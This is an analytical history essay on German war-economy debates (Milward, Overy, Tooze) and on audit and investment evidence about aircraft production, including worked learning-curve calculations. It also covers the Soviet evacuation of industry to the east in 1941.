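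If the decision to mobilize fully came late, the form of government may have been part of the reason. Milward argues that fear of unrest caused delay, and writes that the files of Berlin's police chief were full of worried forecasts of trouble over minor hardships. Hitler depended on party organizations that resisted any cut in living standards, and the Gauleiter, the party's regional bosses, defended the skilled workers and factories in their districts against central planners. Resistance was particularly stubborn in Thuringia. But Milward also believed that dictatorship made it easier to switch production between weapons, because an order from Hitler overrode all others, whereas the democracies found it almost impossible to settle which orders should come first.

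Milward himself acknowledged two weaknesses in the thesis. He wrote that economic records alone could not establish what kind of war Hitler was planning, and he found the sources on aircraft, naval production and parts of war finance inadequate. Aircraft alone accounted for about two-fifths of arms output, so the inadequate sources leave a large gap in the evidence for a limited war economy.

### Overy's reply

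Overy argues that the German government ordered large programmes and restricted civilian consumption between 1939 and 1941, but that industry failed to turn these resources into weapons. He therefore rejects the claim that Germany made only a limited effort before 1942. If output per munitions worker had stayed at its 1939 level instead of falling to 76 per cent of it, the same workforce would have produced about a third more in 1941.

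If Overy is right, the thesis relies on the wrong figures to judge Germany's intentions. Output can be low because a government asked for little, or because it asked for a great deal and its industry worked badly. Spending is a better guide to what the government wanted. Harrison estimates that Germany spent just over half of its national income on the military in 1941, nearly as large a share as Britain, which is not usually thought to have planned for a short war. Germany had also started its largest aircraft programme, for the Ju 88 bomber, in 1938. Budraß and colleagues note that heavy investment in arms production in 1940 and 1941 might indicate that the leadership was preparing for a long war from the start.

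The figures on consumption are less decisive. Robert Gordon (2009), in *Review of The Wages of Destruction*, quotes estimates by two other historians, Avraham Barkai and Werner Abelshauser:

| 1936 = 100 | 1933 | 1939 | 1942 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real consumption per head (Barkai) | 88 | 108 | 100 |
| Industrial output of consumer goods (Abelshauser) | – | 110 | 95 |

Germany increased both armaments and civilian consumption until 1939, as Klein claimed. Gordon uses the figures to criticize Tooze for giving the impression that consumption stagnated in the 1930s. During the war, consumption per head fell by about 7 per cent and consumer goods output by about 14 per cent. But the quoted figures skip from 1939 to 1942, so they do not show how much of the fall came before Hitler gave up on a short war. Some consumer goods, such as clothing and boots, presumably went to soldiers, in which case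 civilians had less than the output figures suggest.

On the whole, Overy is more convincing about 1939 to 1941, because an economy that spends half its income on war is hard to call limited. Klein and Milward are more convincing about the years before 1939, when the regime chose finished weapons over a broad expansion of capacity, though synthetic fuel and rubber were important exceptions. Both views could be right if a government that had not prepared for a long war found itself in one and spent heavily to little effect.

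Overy is much closer to Kaldor on what happened after 1941. Gordon summarizes his view as being that German officials failed to appreciate American mass production and ordered too many variants of weapons at an unnecessarily high quality, and that production stagnated until Speer revived it. In the comparison of regimes, Overy's account reflects worse on the dictatorship than Milward's, because it implies that the government ordered weapons and waited years for them.

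### Tooze on steel, labour and the surge of 1944

Tooze puts less weight on mismanagement of German arms factories and more on shortages, such as that of steel. Gordon recounts how German confiscations and a lack of fuel demoralized French farmers, and how France's harvest fell by half between 1938 and 1941. Hungry coal miners then worked less, and the shortage of coal made Germany's shortage of steel worse. Labour was equally scarce. Germany had called up nearly all its young men for the invasion of the Soviet Union and had almost nobody in reserve. Yet by Tooze's count, seven million forced labourers and prisoners of war died of the conditions in which the regime kept them. The regime partly caused these shortages, so the form of government remains part of the explanation.

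Control over scarce steel may also explain some of Speer's successes. According to his ministry's confidential diary, tank production held up under bombing in 1943 because he could supply it with extra steel from "secret sources" that the planning office did not know about. Giving one programme priority raises its output quickly, but lost output in whatever would otherwise have used the steel offsets part of the gain.

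Tooze is most sceptical about the surge of 1944. In late February, American bombers attacked all the major German aircraft factories for six days. The aviation ministry then agreed to share control of aircraft production with Speer's ministry in a new Fighter Staff. Speer nominally headed it, but he was ill until May, and Milch ran it with Speer's deputy Karl Otto Saur. Monthly aircraft production rose from 1,323 in February to 3,538 by September. Tooze attributes two-thirds of the increase in the armaments index between February and July to the Fighter Staff's programme.

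The timing does not fit Saur's claim that his intervention revolutionized the industry. Even the simplest fighter took six months to build from raw material, so measures taken in late February could not have their full effect before August. The aviation ministry had obtained 560,000 additional workers during 1943 and expanded engine production. That autumn it had drafted a plan for 5,390 aircraft a month by July 1944. Saur and his experts declared the plan unachievable, but adopted a nearly identical one once they were in charge. In June 1944, Speer told journalists that the real reason for the speedy recovery was capacity transferred from the tank industry.

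Measuring from February also overstates the Fighter Staff's success. Aircraft output by weight doubled between February and July, but February was the month of the bombing, when the aircraft index stood at 186, well below its 1943 average of 216. The rise from that average was closer to 70 per cent.

Some of the increase came from extreme coercion. The working week in aircraft factories rose to 72 hours, and Saur and Milch toured the plants in a special train to punish managers on the spot. By the summer of 1944, an estimated 35 per cent of the output credited to Messerschmitt's Regensburg factory came from SS-run subcontractors that used concentration camp prisoners. At least 20,000 people died in the Flossenbürg camp system, one of the two involved. Tooze argues that coercion explains only part of the increase, and that Speer's control over materials, labour, food and transport mattered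 more.

By a rough calculation, two-fifths of the "miracle" is in doubt. The index rose by 222 points between early 1942 and July 1944. About 29 of these points came by March 1942, before Speer's reforms can have had much effect, and about 60 came from aircraft in the last five months, for which the aviation ministry had done much of the preparation. The rest also includes the growth in aircraft output under Milch before 1944.

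Speer gained formal control over the whole aircraft industry only on 1 August 1944. According to Tooze, this was the first time that a single authority had run the entire German arms effort. Output had already peaked in July, so this centralization cannot have caused the rise. Bombing and military defeat explain the later decline much better than the reorganization does.

### Officials with reputations to protect

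Many of the statistics and much of the testimony came from men who benefited from a favourable account. Tooze finds it inexplicable that Allied interrogators made Saur one of their chief sources and took his story at face value. Milch was charged with crimes against humanity over his work with the Fighter Staff, so the officials involved had strong reason to attribute the increase to good organization instead of forced labour. Speer promoted his own legend for decades, and Tooze recalls in *chartbook newsletter 25* that Speer became a media star after his release from prison, with talk of miraculous productivity gains that had come too late.

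Other witnesses had interests too. Walter Rohland told the Allies after the war that Germany could have made more and better steel if the state had never founded the Hermann Göring Works. Milward accepts this completely. But Rohland had run a private steel company that competed with the state for investment, and he was one of Speer's main supporters in heavy industry. The aviation ministry's report on the Fighter Staff, which supplies much of Tooze's case against Saur, came from officials who had just lost their independence to Speer. Tooze admits that they had motives of their own.

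In at least one case, Speer falsified his figures outright. In August 1944, he wanted to tell the Gauleiter that July had been a record month, so he added the expected output of the first week of August to the July total. The index probably does not include the whole extra week, because removing a week's output would reduce July from 322 to about 263, far below June and August, which both stood at 297. Still, July's lead over those two months, and so the exact date of the peak, is less certain than the index suggests.

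These sources are most credible where they go against the interests of the people who produced them. Speer had nothing to gain by admitting that he had moved capacity out of the tank industry, and the diary entry about secret steel was not meant for publication. The broad rise in output is also fairly certain, since even critics of the index accept it. Its causes are much less certain, because ministry officials saw their own orders and the weapons delivered but knew little about how individual firms used their workers and machines. Budraß and colleagues point out that the favourable view of Speer still relies mainly on government documents, national statistics and his autobiography.

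## What company audits and investment records show about German mobilization

Auditors' reports on aircraft companies give details about individual factories, which help show whether German output rose late because the government decided late or because factories needed years to turn its decisions into aircraft.

### Seven aircraft companies and their auditors

Budraß and colleagues used audit reports from the Deutsche Revisions- und Treuhand AG, which checked companies that the state partly owned or whose debts it guaranteed. The seven companies in the study employed about 97,000 blue-collar workers in 1939, nearly half of them at Junkers. The state owned at least part of four of the seven, so the sample leans towards companies that officials could influence directly.

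A company's official balance sheet was a poor guide to its real capacity. The government let arms firms write off new plant much faster than it wore out, and many firms leased factories that never appeared among their assets. Budraß and colleagues corrected for both:

adjusted assets = official assets + (1 − r) × special write-offs + leased plant

Here r is the share of its assets that a firm normally wrote off in a year. Suppose a hypothetical firm had official assets of 10 million marks, special write-offs of 4 million, a normal write-off rate of 10 per cent and leased plant worth 2 million. It would have been using plant worth 15.6 million marks, 56 per cent more than its books showed.

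| Average growth per year, % | Before 1941 | 1941 | After 1941 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted fixed assets | 18.3 | 16.3 | 8.3 |
| Blue-collar workers | 24.5 | 12.9 | 9.7 |

The firms' assets grew fastest before 1941, when the Blitzkrieg economy thesis implies there should have been little investment in new capacity. The averages are crude, because they give Siebel, with 3,000 workers, the same weight as Junkers, with 47,000. Junkers was still adding 18.5 per cent a year to its assets after 1941, so the later slowdown was probably milder than the table suggests.

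### The Ju 88 programme

In May 1938 the aviation ministry chose the Ju 88, a twin-engined bomber designed by Junkers, as one of the air force's main weapons. Companies that had built different aircraft had to stop and convert their plants. The ministry grouped the producers into divisions and gave most firms only a few components to make, so that each could work in long runs. Arado, for instance, made wings and assembled aircraft, while Henschel made fuselages and engine mountings. Weser took over production of the older Ju 87 dive bomber to free capacity at Junkers. Under the 1939 plan, output would peak at 300 Ju 88s a month.

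The ministry also gave Junkers the powers of a state agency. Junkers distributed raw materials and labour among the other companies and could direct their production decisions. It shared its designs and methods with them and sent technical help. The other companies resisted sharply at first because a competitor was now giving them orders. Speer's committees followed about four years later, and Budraß and colleagues find some evidence that he modelled them on the Ju 88 programme.

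The ministry had already adopted fixed prices for series production in spring 1937, after procurement officials complained that aircraft makers were inflating their labour costs. It set the price of each batch from the costs of earlier batches and a forecast of further savings. A company could keep what it saved beyond the forecast only while its profit stayed below a ceiling, at first 10 per cent of sales. Even state-owned companies had a reason to cut costs, because bonuses tied to profit made up 20 to 50 per cent of the pay of Junkers' board members.

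In practice, prices fell later than the companies' costs. In 1942 Siebel cut its labour costs per set of wings by about 25 per cent over a run of batches for which the ministry expected no further savings. At Junkers, profits per aircraft rose while a price was in force and dropped at each of three price cuts. Its costs fell sharply as soon as the third cut took effect, and Budraß and colleagues suspect that it had been holding improvements back until then.

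The ministry weakened these incentives by cutting some prices retrospectively. In 1940 this reduced Arado's profit from 13.5 to 9 per cent of sales. Repairs and prototypes also stayed on cost-plus terms, so a company could have charged series production costs to that work, although the audits contain no proven case of this.

### How learning raises output without a new policy

Learning by doing is the fall in labour hours per unit as a factory's cumulative output grows. The usual formula is:

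hours for unit n = A · n^(−b)

A is the number of hours for the first unit, and b determines how quickly the hours fall. Every doubling of cumulative output multiplies the hours by 2^(−b). If b is 0.33, the factor is about 0.8, so the 200th aircraft takes about a fifth less labour than the 100th, and the 2,000th about a fifth less than the 1,000th. The savings come quickly at first because the early doublings take only a few aircraft.

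German planners had known about this pattern since 1929, when Wolfram von Richthofen, later a senior official in the aviation ministry, described it in his doctoral thesis. He found that the hours Junkers needed per ton of aircraft fell from 21,400 for the first aircraft to 3,600 for the 50th, which works out at 27 per cent less each time total output doubled. At Dornier, where his figures stop at the 12th aircraft, the saving was only about 10 per cent per doubling. The ministry later drew learning curves for individual companies and predicted that Junkers would need 25,000 hours for its 1,000th Ju 88.

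Three companies, Junkers, ATG and Siebel, needed an average of 100,000 hours per Ju 88 in October 1939 and 15,317 in August 1941. Budraß and colleagues date these figures by month and not by unit number, so using the formula requires an assumption. Suppose that the first figure belongs to the 10th aircraft and the second to the 3,000th. Cumulative output then grew 300-fold while the hours fell by a factor of 6.53:

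b = ln 6.53 / ln 300 = 0.329

A = 100,000 × 10^0.329 ≈ 213,000 hours

This curve gives about 22,000 hours for the 1,000th aircraft, close to the ministry's forecast. If a constant workforce supplies three million hours a month, an invented figure, monthly output is three million divided by the hours per aircraft, and each month's production reduces the hours that later aircraft need.

| Date | Aircraft built so far | Hours per aircraft | Aircraft per month |
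|---|---|---|---|
| October 1939 | 10 | 100,000 | 30 |
| October 1940 | 1,220 | 20,600 | 146 |
| August 1941 | 2,940 | 15,400 | 195 |
| September 1943 | 8,940 | 10,700 | 280 |

Output rises more than sixfold in 22 months without new workers, machines, contracts or a new minister, but by only 44 per cent over the next 25 months. Learning can therefore explain a steep early rise much better than a large late increase, for which the factories needed more labour and plant or better methods.

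The result is sensitive to the assumed unit numbers. If the October 1939 figure is for the 50th aircraft, b rises to 0.46 and each doubling of cumulative output cuts hours per aircraft by 27 per cent, as in Richthofen's figures for Junkers. The steeper curve also fits the later evidence better. Junkers needed about 7,000 hours per aircraft by the autumn of 1943. For the last of the roughly 14,000 Ju 88s, the first curve gives 9,200 hours and the steeper one 7,600.

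### How far productivity slowed after 1941

Budraß and colleagues conclude that productivity grew much faster before Speer took office than after. Value added per worker (a company's output minus the materials and parts it bought) grew by 17.3 per cent in both 1938 and 1939, 9.2 per cent in 1940, 6 per cent in 1941, 3.5 per cent in 1942 and 3.7 per cent in 1943. Cumulative growth was 59 per cent from 1938 to 1941 and 7 per cent in 1942 and 1943.

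These figures exaggerate the slowdown because they use current prices, which were falling. The cost of a Ju 88 at Junkers fell by a third between 1940/41 and 1942/43, while the companies' profit margins changed little, so prices must have fallen by roughly as much. The hours needed to build each aircraft fell by a factor of 6.5 in the 22 months to August 1941 and by a factor of about 2.2 in the next two years, though the second figure compares an average for three companies with a later figure for Junkers alone. Progress slowed, as one would expect from a learning curve, but it was still fast. The audits do show that the decisive changes in contracts and organization came before Speer, but not that productivity had nearly stopped growing by the time he arrived.

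Some of the fall in hours may also reflect outsourcing rather than learning. Budrass, Scherner and Streb (2009), in *Fixed‐price contracts, learning, and outsourcing*, extended the audit study and named outsourcing as the second main cause of productivity growth, which economic historians had mostly overlooked. In 1942/43, for example, ATG outsourced its engine mountings to the car maker Opel and its tail units to a metalware manufacturer. A supplier that concentrates on one part can make it more cheaply. But the aircraft company's count also leaves out the supplier's hours, so it falls even if the part takes as much labour as before. At Junkers, material costs per aircraft fell by 29 per cent in two years, which would have been unlikely if the company had only moved work elsewhere.

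It is also unclear whether workers or managers did the learning. Each year from 1939 to 1942, Junkers hired new workers equal to 38 to 45 per cent of its year-end workforce and lost between a fifth and a third of its staff. Many workers cannot have stayed long enough to become skilled. Budraß and colleagues therefore think that managers learned how to organize production for inexperienced workers, much as they did at Boeing's B-17 bomber plant in Seattle. At Siebel, the number of workers needed for the final assembly of one Ju 88 fell from 9 in 1941 to 2.2 in 1943, and the auditor attributed the drop to assembly lines.

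This complicates the invented example above, since managers had to design the assembly lines, which do not appear automatically after a company has built a certain number of aircraft. Some of the later improvements coincided with Speer's campaign, but the methods came from companies that had been building the same bomber for years under rules that predated him.

The government could also undo what factories had learned from experience. In 1940 Heinkel's Oranienburg plant had the highest value added per worker of the seven companies. The ministry then moved it from complete He 111 bombers to Ju 88 wings, in 1942 to the new He 177 bomber, and in 1944 to assembling fighters. By 1942 its productivity had fallen below that of five of the other six. Henschel spent months in 1943 preparing to build a heavy fighter, but the ministry withdrew the order when the conversion was almost complete. Even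 if a dictatorship could order such switches more easily than a democracy, as Milward thought, each one lost a factory some of the efficiency it had gained from experience.

### Where the additional workers came from

After 1941 the companies building the Ju 88 raised output largely by adding workers and plant and by using their plant more fully. They had built more capacity in the late 1930s than they could staff, and labour shortages often kept them from running two or three shifts. At first they lengthened the working week, which at Junkers rose from 53 hours in 1938/39 to 58 in 1940/41.

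German women did not fill the gap. In 1940, 74 per cent of the female blue-collar workers at one Arado plant quit, and the share of women in the company's blue-collar workforce fell from 19.9 per cent in 1939 to 15.1 per cent in 1941. The auditors gave no reason, but Budraß and colleagues suggest bad working conditions or the state's payments to soldiers' wives, which could reach 85 per cent of the husband's former wage. If the payments were the cause, the government was making the shortage worse. German civilians drafted into arms factories were not much help either. Arado dismissed 1,100 workers as unsuitable in 1942, some of whom may have been feigning incompetence to get home.

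Companies turned to foreign workers, whose number in German arms production grew sevenfold to 3.5 million between 1941 and 1944. Over the same years, the total number of Germans the armed forces had called up rose from 7.4 million to 12.4 million. Much of the foreign labour therefore replaced Germans who had gone to the front, so the arms workforce as a whole grew far less than sevenfold.

Heinkel's records show that its Oranienburg plant expanded its workforce by 40 per cent between the summers of 1941 and 1942, mainly with foreign civilians, many of them Russian women. In summer 1942 management decided to run more than one shift and took the additional workers from the nearby concentration camp. Camp prisoners made up 11 per cent of the plant's blue-collar workers that September and 53 per cent in March 1944, when fewer than a third of the blue-collar workers were German. No other company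 in the study relied on camp labour to this extent. At Junkers, prisoners of war and camp prisoners together were about 2 per cent of employees in September 1943, but foreign civilians were more than a third.

An aviation ministry document put the productivity of Russian women and skilled Czech workers at 90 to 100 per cent of the German level, French and Belgian workers at 80 to 95 per cent, and Dutch and Danish workers at 50 to 70 per cent. These estimates are rough, and officials had reasons to praise a labour policy they depended on. But the estimates fit the finding that the production system mattered more than individual experience, because assembly lines let companies use untrained people they had forced to work.

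### Investment beyond the aircraft industry

Aircraft makers were probably not typical of the arms industry. Streb and Vonyó (2014), in *Historical Economics of Wars in the 20th Century*, note that learning raises productivity most where the work is complex, as in aircraft production. Filling shells is simpler, and learning cannot explain why ammunition output fell in late 1940.

The revised series by Scherner and Streb partly answers the objection, because it covers the whole arms industry and also has no break in 1942. But that series slumps in 1941, while value added per worker at the seven aircraft companies rose by 6 per cent, so the companies were untypical in at least this respect.

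The audits make Scherner and Streb's explanation for the slump, new suppliers and new machinery, plausible. Average hours per Ju 88 rose temporarily in spring 1940, when ATG and Siebel started production, and again in spring 1941, when the companies switched to a new version. If many arms firms were adjusting to new suppliers and machines at once, national productivity could fall even as capacity grew. This would not rule out Milward's explanation that the government had cut its orders.

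Investment records cover earlier years. In *Nazi Germany's preparation for war* (2010), Scherner used previously neglected sources to reconstruct industrial investment and found a boom from 1936/37 that served mainly to expand the industrial base for war. In *‘Armament in depth’ or ‘armament in breadth’?* (2012), he found that arms purchases stagnated between 1937 and 1939 while investment in the munitions industries grew considerably. The American bombing survey had reported nearly the opposite, that Germany armed "in width" but not "in depth". A government that wanted only short wars would have had little reason to hold back purchases while building factories.

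The German state paid for many of these factories because companies feared being left with useless capacity after the war. Streb and Vonyó point out that Britain's democratic government had to finance arms plants in the late 1930s for the same reason.

Surveys of machine tools, the power-driven machines that cut metal, provide a check from a different kind of source. *Machine tools and mass production in the armaments boom*, by Ristuccia and Tooze, compares official German surveys with those of an American engineering magazine. The categories vary a little between surveys.

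| Date of count | Germany | United States | German tools per worker (US = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 702,000 | 1,048,000 | 0.91 |
| 1938 (Germany), 1940 (US) | 990,000 | 941,000 | 0.97 |
| January 1945 | 1,565,000 | 1,518,000 | 1.47 |

Germany increased its stock of machine tools by about 40 per cent before the war, while the American stock shrank in the Depression. Ristuccia and Tooze reject most of the bombing survey's view that the large number of machines Germany owned by 1944 was a hoard of old general-purpose tools that firms kept as protection against inflation. A third of German machine tools in 1938 were less than eight years old, while 29 per cent of American ones in 1940 had been bought in the previous decade. Many of the new German tools were for mass production, though firms also stockpiled ordinary lathes. Germany remained short of one advanced type, the multiple-spindle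 automatic lathe. It had 9,500 of these at the end of the war, compared with 45,000 in the United States.

To separate the effect of machines from that of workers, Ristuccia and Tooze used a standard accounting formula:

growth of output = 0.3 × growth of machine tools + 0.7 × growth of labour + residual

The residual is whatever growth the additional machines and workers do not explain. Their results for metalworking, in percentages over each whole period, are:

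| | Output | Machine tools | Labour | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1929–39 | 60 | 43 | 64 | 2 |
| Germany, 1939–44 | 103 | 57 | 35 | 61 |
| Germany, 1929–44 | 225 | 125 | 122 | 102 |
| United States, 1929–44 | 282 | 36 | 133 | 178 |

German growth before the war came almost entirely from more machines and workers. During the war, about 60 per cent of it came from the residual, which includes learning, longer production runs and better organization. However, the formula behind this figure is exact only for small changes. Logarithms suit large changes better, and using them reduces the residual's share to about half. The calculation also counts workers rather than hours, so a longer working week looks like higher efficiency. Because it treats 1939 to 1944 as a single period, it cannot show whether the gain came before or after Speer's appointment.

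The comparison with the United States suggests that Germany's growth in output required heavy investment in machine tools. American metalworking output nearly quadrupled with about a third more machine tools, while Germany needed more than twice as many to roughly triple its own. Building each additional machine took steel and skilled labour that could have been used to make weapons. This investment may help explain why such a large German military effort produced so few weapons in the early years of the war.

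### How much of the delay was decision lag

Most of this evidence suggests that Germany made its decisions early. The investment boom began in 1936/37, aircraft makers got fixed prices in 1937, and the ministry chose the Ju 88 in 1938, 16 months before the war. Budraß and colleagues report that production was running smoothly around the end of 1941, 43 months after that choice. Since the decision came before the war, none of the programme's delay in the first 27 months of fighting came from waiting for one. That time went into building plant, converting companies and learning.

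The 31 months from then until the peak of July 1944 are harder to divide. A steady rise that ends only when bombing and defeat stop it will always peak late, whatever the government decided at the start. But steady growth does not prove that policy made no difference. With a fixed workforce, growth would have slowed after 1941, as in the worked example, so someone had to keep supplying labour and materials. Milch's ministry did most of this for aircraft, and Speer's may have done the same for the rest of the arms industry.

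The delay in expanding the workforce probably held back output more than any other late decision. Aircraft companies had plant they could not run around the clock in 1940, yet Germany did not use foreign workers on a mass scale until 1941 and 1942. The regime could have brought in workers earlier, by coercion or by employing more German women. Nobody has estimated how much earlier output would then have peaked, and the new workers would still have needed time to fit into production.

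For aircraft, which made up two-fifths of arms output, the conversion lag was much longer than the decision lag. The case is weaker for the other three-fifths. The investment figures show that the government prepared early but not how quickly each industry learned, and the cuts in ammunition in 1940 and in weapons in 1941 look at least partly like choices. The studies also overlap in authorship, since Scherner or Streb, or both, wrote all of them except the one on machine tools. Even so, the older view that the government hardly tried before 1942 is difficult to reconcile with the factories it had already paid for. Germany is therefore a fair test of how quickly a dictatorship can convert its industry, and in aircraft, its largest arms programme, the conversion took more than three years.

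## How the Soviet Union moved its factories east in 1941 and 1942

German aircraft makers needed more than three years to convert factories that stayed in place. Soviet managers had to take their factories apart, move them hundreds of kilometres by rail and start them up again while the German army advanced. Some factories were running again within three months, while others had still not restarted a year later. How long this took depended largely on when the order to leave arrived and how many skilled workers moved with the factory.

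### Why there was no usable plan

Lennart Samuelson reports in *The southern Urals as a touchstone for Soviet wartime performance* (Stockholm School of Economics) that Soviet contingency plans from the mid-1920s included evacuation projects. These listed important factories within range of enemy bombers and prepared sites for them in the interior. According to HistClo, an amateur history site that relies here on a book by historian Rebecca Manley, the government's Council of Labour and Defence had the task of drafting such plans. But officials had no usable plan in June 1941.

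By then, Soviet military doctrine had ruled out a war in which factories would need to be evacuated. Harrison explains in *Barbarossa* (1992) that the Red Army intended to stop any invader at the border and immediately carry the fighting onto enemy soil. During the purge of 1937–38, the regime executed or imprisoned officers who thought the army might have to retreat. After that, any plan to move factories out of Ukraine implied that the Germans would reach them, which had become treasonous to suggest. Edwards writes that Stalin feared such planning would encourage defeatism. Fassbender adds in *The Transfer of Soviet Factories During World War II*, published on his personal website, that Stalin refused to consider evacuation plans even as a precaution.

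Cost also kept specialized defence plants concentrated in the exposed south and west. Officials talked about spreading arms factories into the interior, but expanding the existing ones was always cheaper.

Factories, cities and industrial ministries all had mobilization plans for switching to war production. Harrison (2008), in *Industry and the Economy*, considers many of these plans superficial or fanciful, and the ammunition plans assumed a short, victorious war. Still, the plans left people in no doubt that they should act at once if war came, without waiting for instructions from Moscow.

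The country also had places to put the factories. *Эвакуация предприятий советской танковой промышленности в 1941 г* (Ermolov, 2010), an archive-based study of the tank industry's evacuation, describes two. At Nizhny Tagil in the Urals, a railway wagon works from the 1930s had large empty halls and its own steelmaking. At Chelyabinsk, a tractor factory had begun preparing to build KV heavy tanks before the war. Nobody had intended these sites for evacuated plants, but even a good plan would have been of little use without them.

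### From the Evacuation Council to the factory gate

On 23 June, the second day of the war, Stalin told the managers of the Kirov works, a tank factory in Leningrad, to look into moving to the Urals. The same day, Panteleimon Ponomarenko, the party leader of Belorussia, telephoned Stalin to ask permission to start evacuating. Rebecca Manley, drawing on Ponomarenko's recollections, writes that Stalin seemed surprised and wondered whether it was necessary. Ponomarenko reported that the Germans were advancing too fast for a large evacuation from some western districts. On 24 June, the day the government created the Evacuation Council, Stalin ordered the removal of the main rolling mill for tank armour from Mariupol in southern Ukraine.

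Three politicians had key roles in the evacuation: Lazar Kaganovich, who ran the railways; Aleksei Kosygin; and the trade union leader Nikolai Shvernik, who headed the Council by August. The Council told ministries which factories to move and to which cities. The State Defence Committee, the war cabinet Stalin formed on 30 June, made these decisions itself for the most important plants.

Ermolov's documents show how this worked for tanks. Vyacheslav Malyshev, the minister responsible for tank production, would write to Stalin and Molotov proposing to move a plant to a particular site. If they agreed, the Committee issued a decree, and Malyshev turned it into detailed orders with deadlines and numbers of railway wagons. Orders could follow a decree very quickly. The Committee decreed the evacuation of the tank plants around Kharkov on 12 September 1941, and Malyshev signed orders for three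 of the four the next day.

Moscow also sent plenipotentiaries, officials with special powers, to the regions that were losing and receiving factories. Nikita Khrushchev was in charge of moving industry in Ukraine. A separate administration under the Council dealt with civilians. Its director, Pamfilov, listed its tasks in *The Civilian Evacuation Committee* (1941) as getting people out, supplying them on the way, and finding them homes and jobs.

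Some local officials organized the loading themselves and removed farm stocks before Moscow told them to. Others fled. Manley describes army officers, party members and factory directors who took scarce state cars to get their own families away.

The hardest decision was when to move a factory. Moving too early stopped weapons production when the army needed it most, but waiting too long risked losing everything. The government usually waited. On the third day of the war, Stalin ordered the Mariupol armour mill to move, but the Committee did not decide to evacuate the whole steelworks until 12 September.

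### Loading and the railways

The evacuation of the Kirov works' diesel engine shop is an example of an orderly move. On 5 July the Committee ordered it to Sverdlovsk in the Urals. Leningrad was still fairly calm, so workers could load all the machinery from one section of the shop onto the same train. By 23 July all 16 trains had left, carrying 1,022 pieces of equipment, 1,000 tonnes of materials and unfinished parts, 3,260 workers and about 6,000 members of their families. All had arrived by 15 August, and the shop's machines were soon in place.

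Ermolov rates this first move by the tank industry as its most successful. There was enough time for it and almost nothing was lost, but the new engine plant still produced only 204 diesel engines in 1941, when the plan called for 500.

Factories rarely stayed together on later trains. According to the historian I. V. Bystrova, railway staff rearranged trains along the way, machines went missing, and the receiving site often got an incomplete plant. Potemkina and Klimanov (2020) cite Bystrova's account in *Современная отечественная историография и перспективы изучения промышленной эвакуации периода Великой Отечественной войны*, a survey of Russian research on the industrial evacuation.

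Troop trains heading west had priority, so evacuation trains could spend days on sidings. German aircraft also bombed the lines. In July 1941 almost half of the country's railway wagons were carrying evacuated people or goods. Harrison points out that planners also had to weigh distance against time. If a train went too far east, its wagons did not return in time for the next load, but if it stopped too soon, the front might catch up with it. *Вопросы эффективности работы Наркомата путей сообщения СССР в первые месяцы Великой Отечественной* (Raizman, 2026), which draws on the railway ministry's archives, finds signs of crisis in the ministry's handling of army and evacuation traffic in the second half of 1941.

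The authorities evacuated much more industry from some places than from others. Workers emptied the Zaporizhstal steelworks in southern Ukraine between 19 August and 5 September. In the Donets Basin, according to Fassbender's figures, the authorities saved only 17 of the 64 steel plants under threat. Stalin ordered the destruction of whatever they had to leave behind.

### Choosing a site and starting again

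The planners preferred to put an evacuated plant inside an existing one, which already had power, materials, housing and often farms to feed its workers. Ministries competed for the best sites. On 5 July Malyshev asked for the wagon works at Nizhny Tagil for the Kirov tank shops, although the government had already promised it to two aircraft factories. He argued that it had strong foundries and forges and was close to suppliers of armour and engines, and he got the site six days later. In September the Committee gave it to a Kharkov plant instead and assigned the Kirov works to Chelyabinsk.

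Equipment did not always go where Moscow had decided to send it. According to research that Potemkina and Klimanov summarize, trains often delivered machines to the wrong place in the regions around Gorky and the middle Volga. In Siberia, ministries fought over space, and some large arms plants were split among several regions. Officials in Yaroslavl, north-east of Moscow, had to find room for factories from Ukraine and Leningrad. In October and November 1941, as the front approached, they also had to evacuate some of their own factories.

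Once the wagons arrived, how quickly a factory restarted depended mainly on the people at the site. At Chelyabinsk, Isaak Zaltsman, the director of the Kirov works, had machines installed in unfinished halls, sometimes without concrete foundations. Elsewhere, workers started machines in the open air and builders put up the walls around them.

Harrison retells a story from Vasilii Emelyanov, a defence manager whom Stalin sent to Chelyabinsk that autumn. The plant could not make some turret parts without a huge press, which would have taken four to six months to install in peacetime. The managers set a target of 17 days and put camp beds and food next to the site so work never had to stop. The press was running within two weeks. Emelyanov was describing his own success, so he may have exaggerated, but his account shows how much the central deadlines depended on local managers.

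Chelyabinsk started production faster than any other evacuated tank plant, building 514 tanks in 1941. But it completed 73 of those between July and September, before most of the Kirov works' tank-making equipment had left Leningrad, so prewar preparations at the tractor factory there partly explain its speed.

### From Kharkov to Nizhny Tagil

Plant 183 in Kharkov, which built the T-34 medium tank, had a much harder journey than the diesel shop. Soviet leaders hoped the front would hold along the Dnieper, and decided to evacuate Kharkov only when the army around Kiev was close to encirclement.

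The plan of 12 September called for half of the plant's equipment and staff to leave by 10 November and the other half to follow only when the first was producing again. Meanwhile, the plant was to keep building at least seven tanks a day. Malyshev allotted it 3,000 wagons and told it to send specialists ahead under its chief engineer. At Nizhny Tagil, builders were to put up two more steel furnaces and wooden houses for 40,000 people. Ermolov admires the planning but concludes that it had little connection with reality because it assumed time the plant did not have.

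On 4 October the Committee scrapped the two stages. On 7 October Malyshev ordered the plant to move everything by 15 October. The Germans entered Kharkov on 25 October.

According to reports written straight after the last trains left, the plants had saved all their equipment except a few immovable items, such as boilers and cranes. They appear to have moved a much smaller share of their staff. Plant 183 had employed 17,988 workers and 3,591 engineers and technicians in 1940, but only 2,859 workers (16 per cent) and 1,456 engineers and technicians (41 per cent) reached Nizhny Tagil. The authorities made up part of the shortage with staff from at least five other factories and 900 people conscripted for work in Moscow. Some of them later fled, partly because spring floods filled their hastily built dugouts.

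Production in Kharkov must have stopped between the order of 7 October and the arrival of the Germans. Fassbender writes that a Ukrainian factory rebuilt in the Urals delivered its first 25 tanks at the beginning of December. He does not name the factory, but plant 183 is the only one in Ermolov's account that matches his description. The gap in production was therefore about six to eight weeks, and the first tanks came less than three months after the first evacuation order.

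Harrison gives a similar figure of seven weeks, but for the Kharkov tractor factory. This is probably a mix-up, since the September plan divided the tractor factory's equipment among five sites.

Measuring recovery by first output makes it look faster than it was. The Kharkov plants had shipped unfinished parts along with their machines, and the first tanks may have been built largely from those parts. The historian N. N. Melnikov, whose work Potemkina and Klimanov summarize, finds that the tank industry in the Urals was not running properly until the middle of 1943. By that standard, plant 183 and its neighbours took about another year and a half to recover after the first deliveries.

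### The plants that left too late

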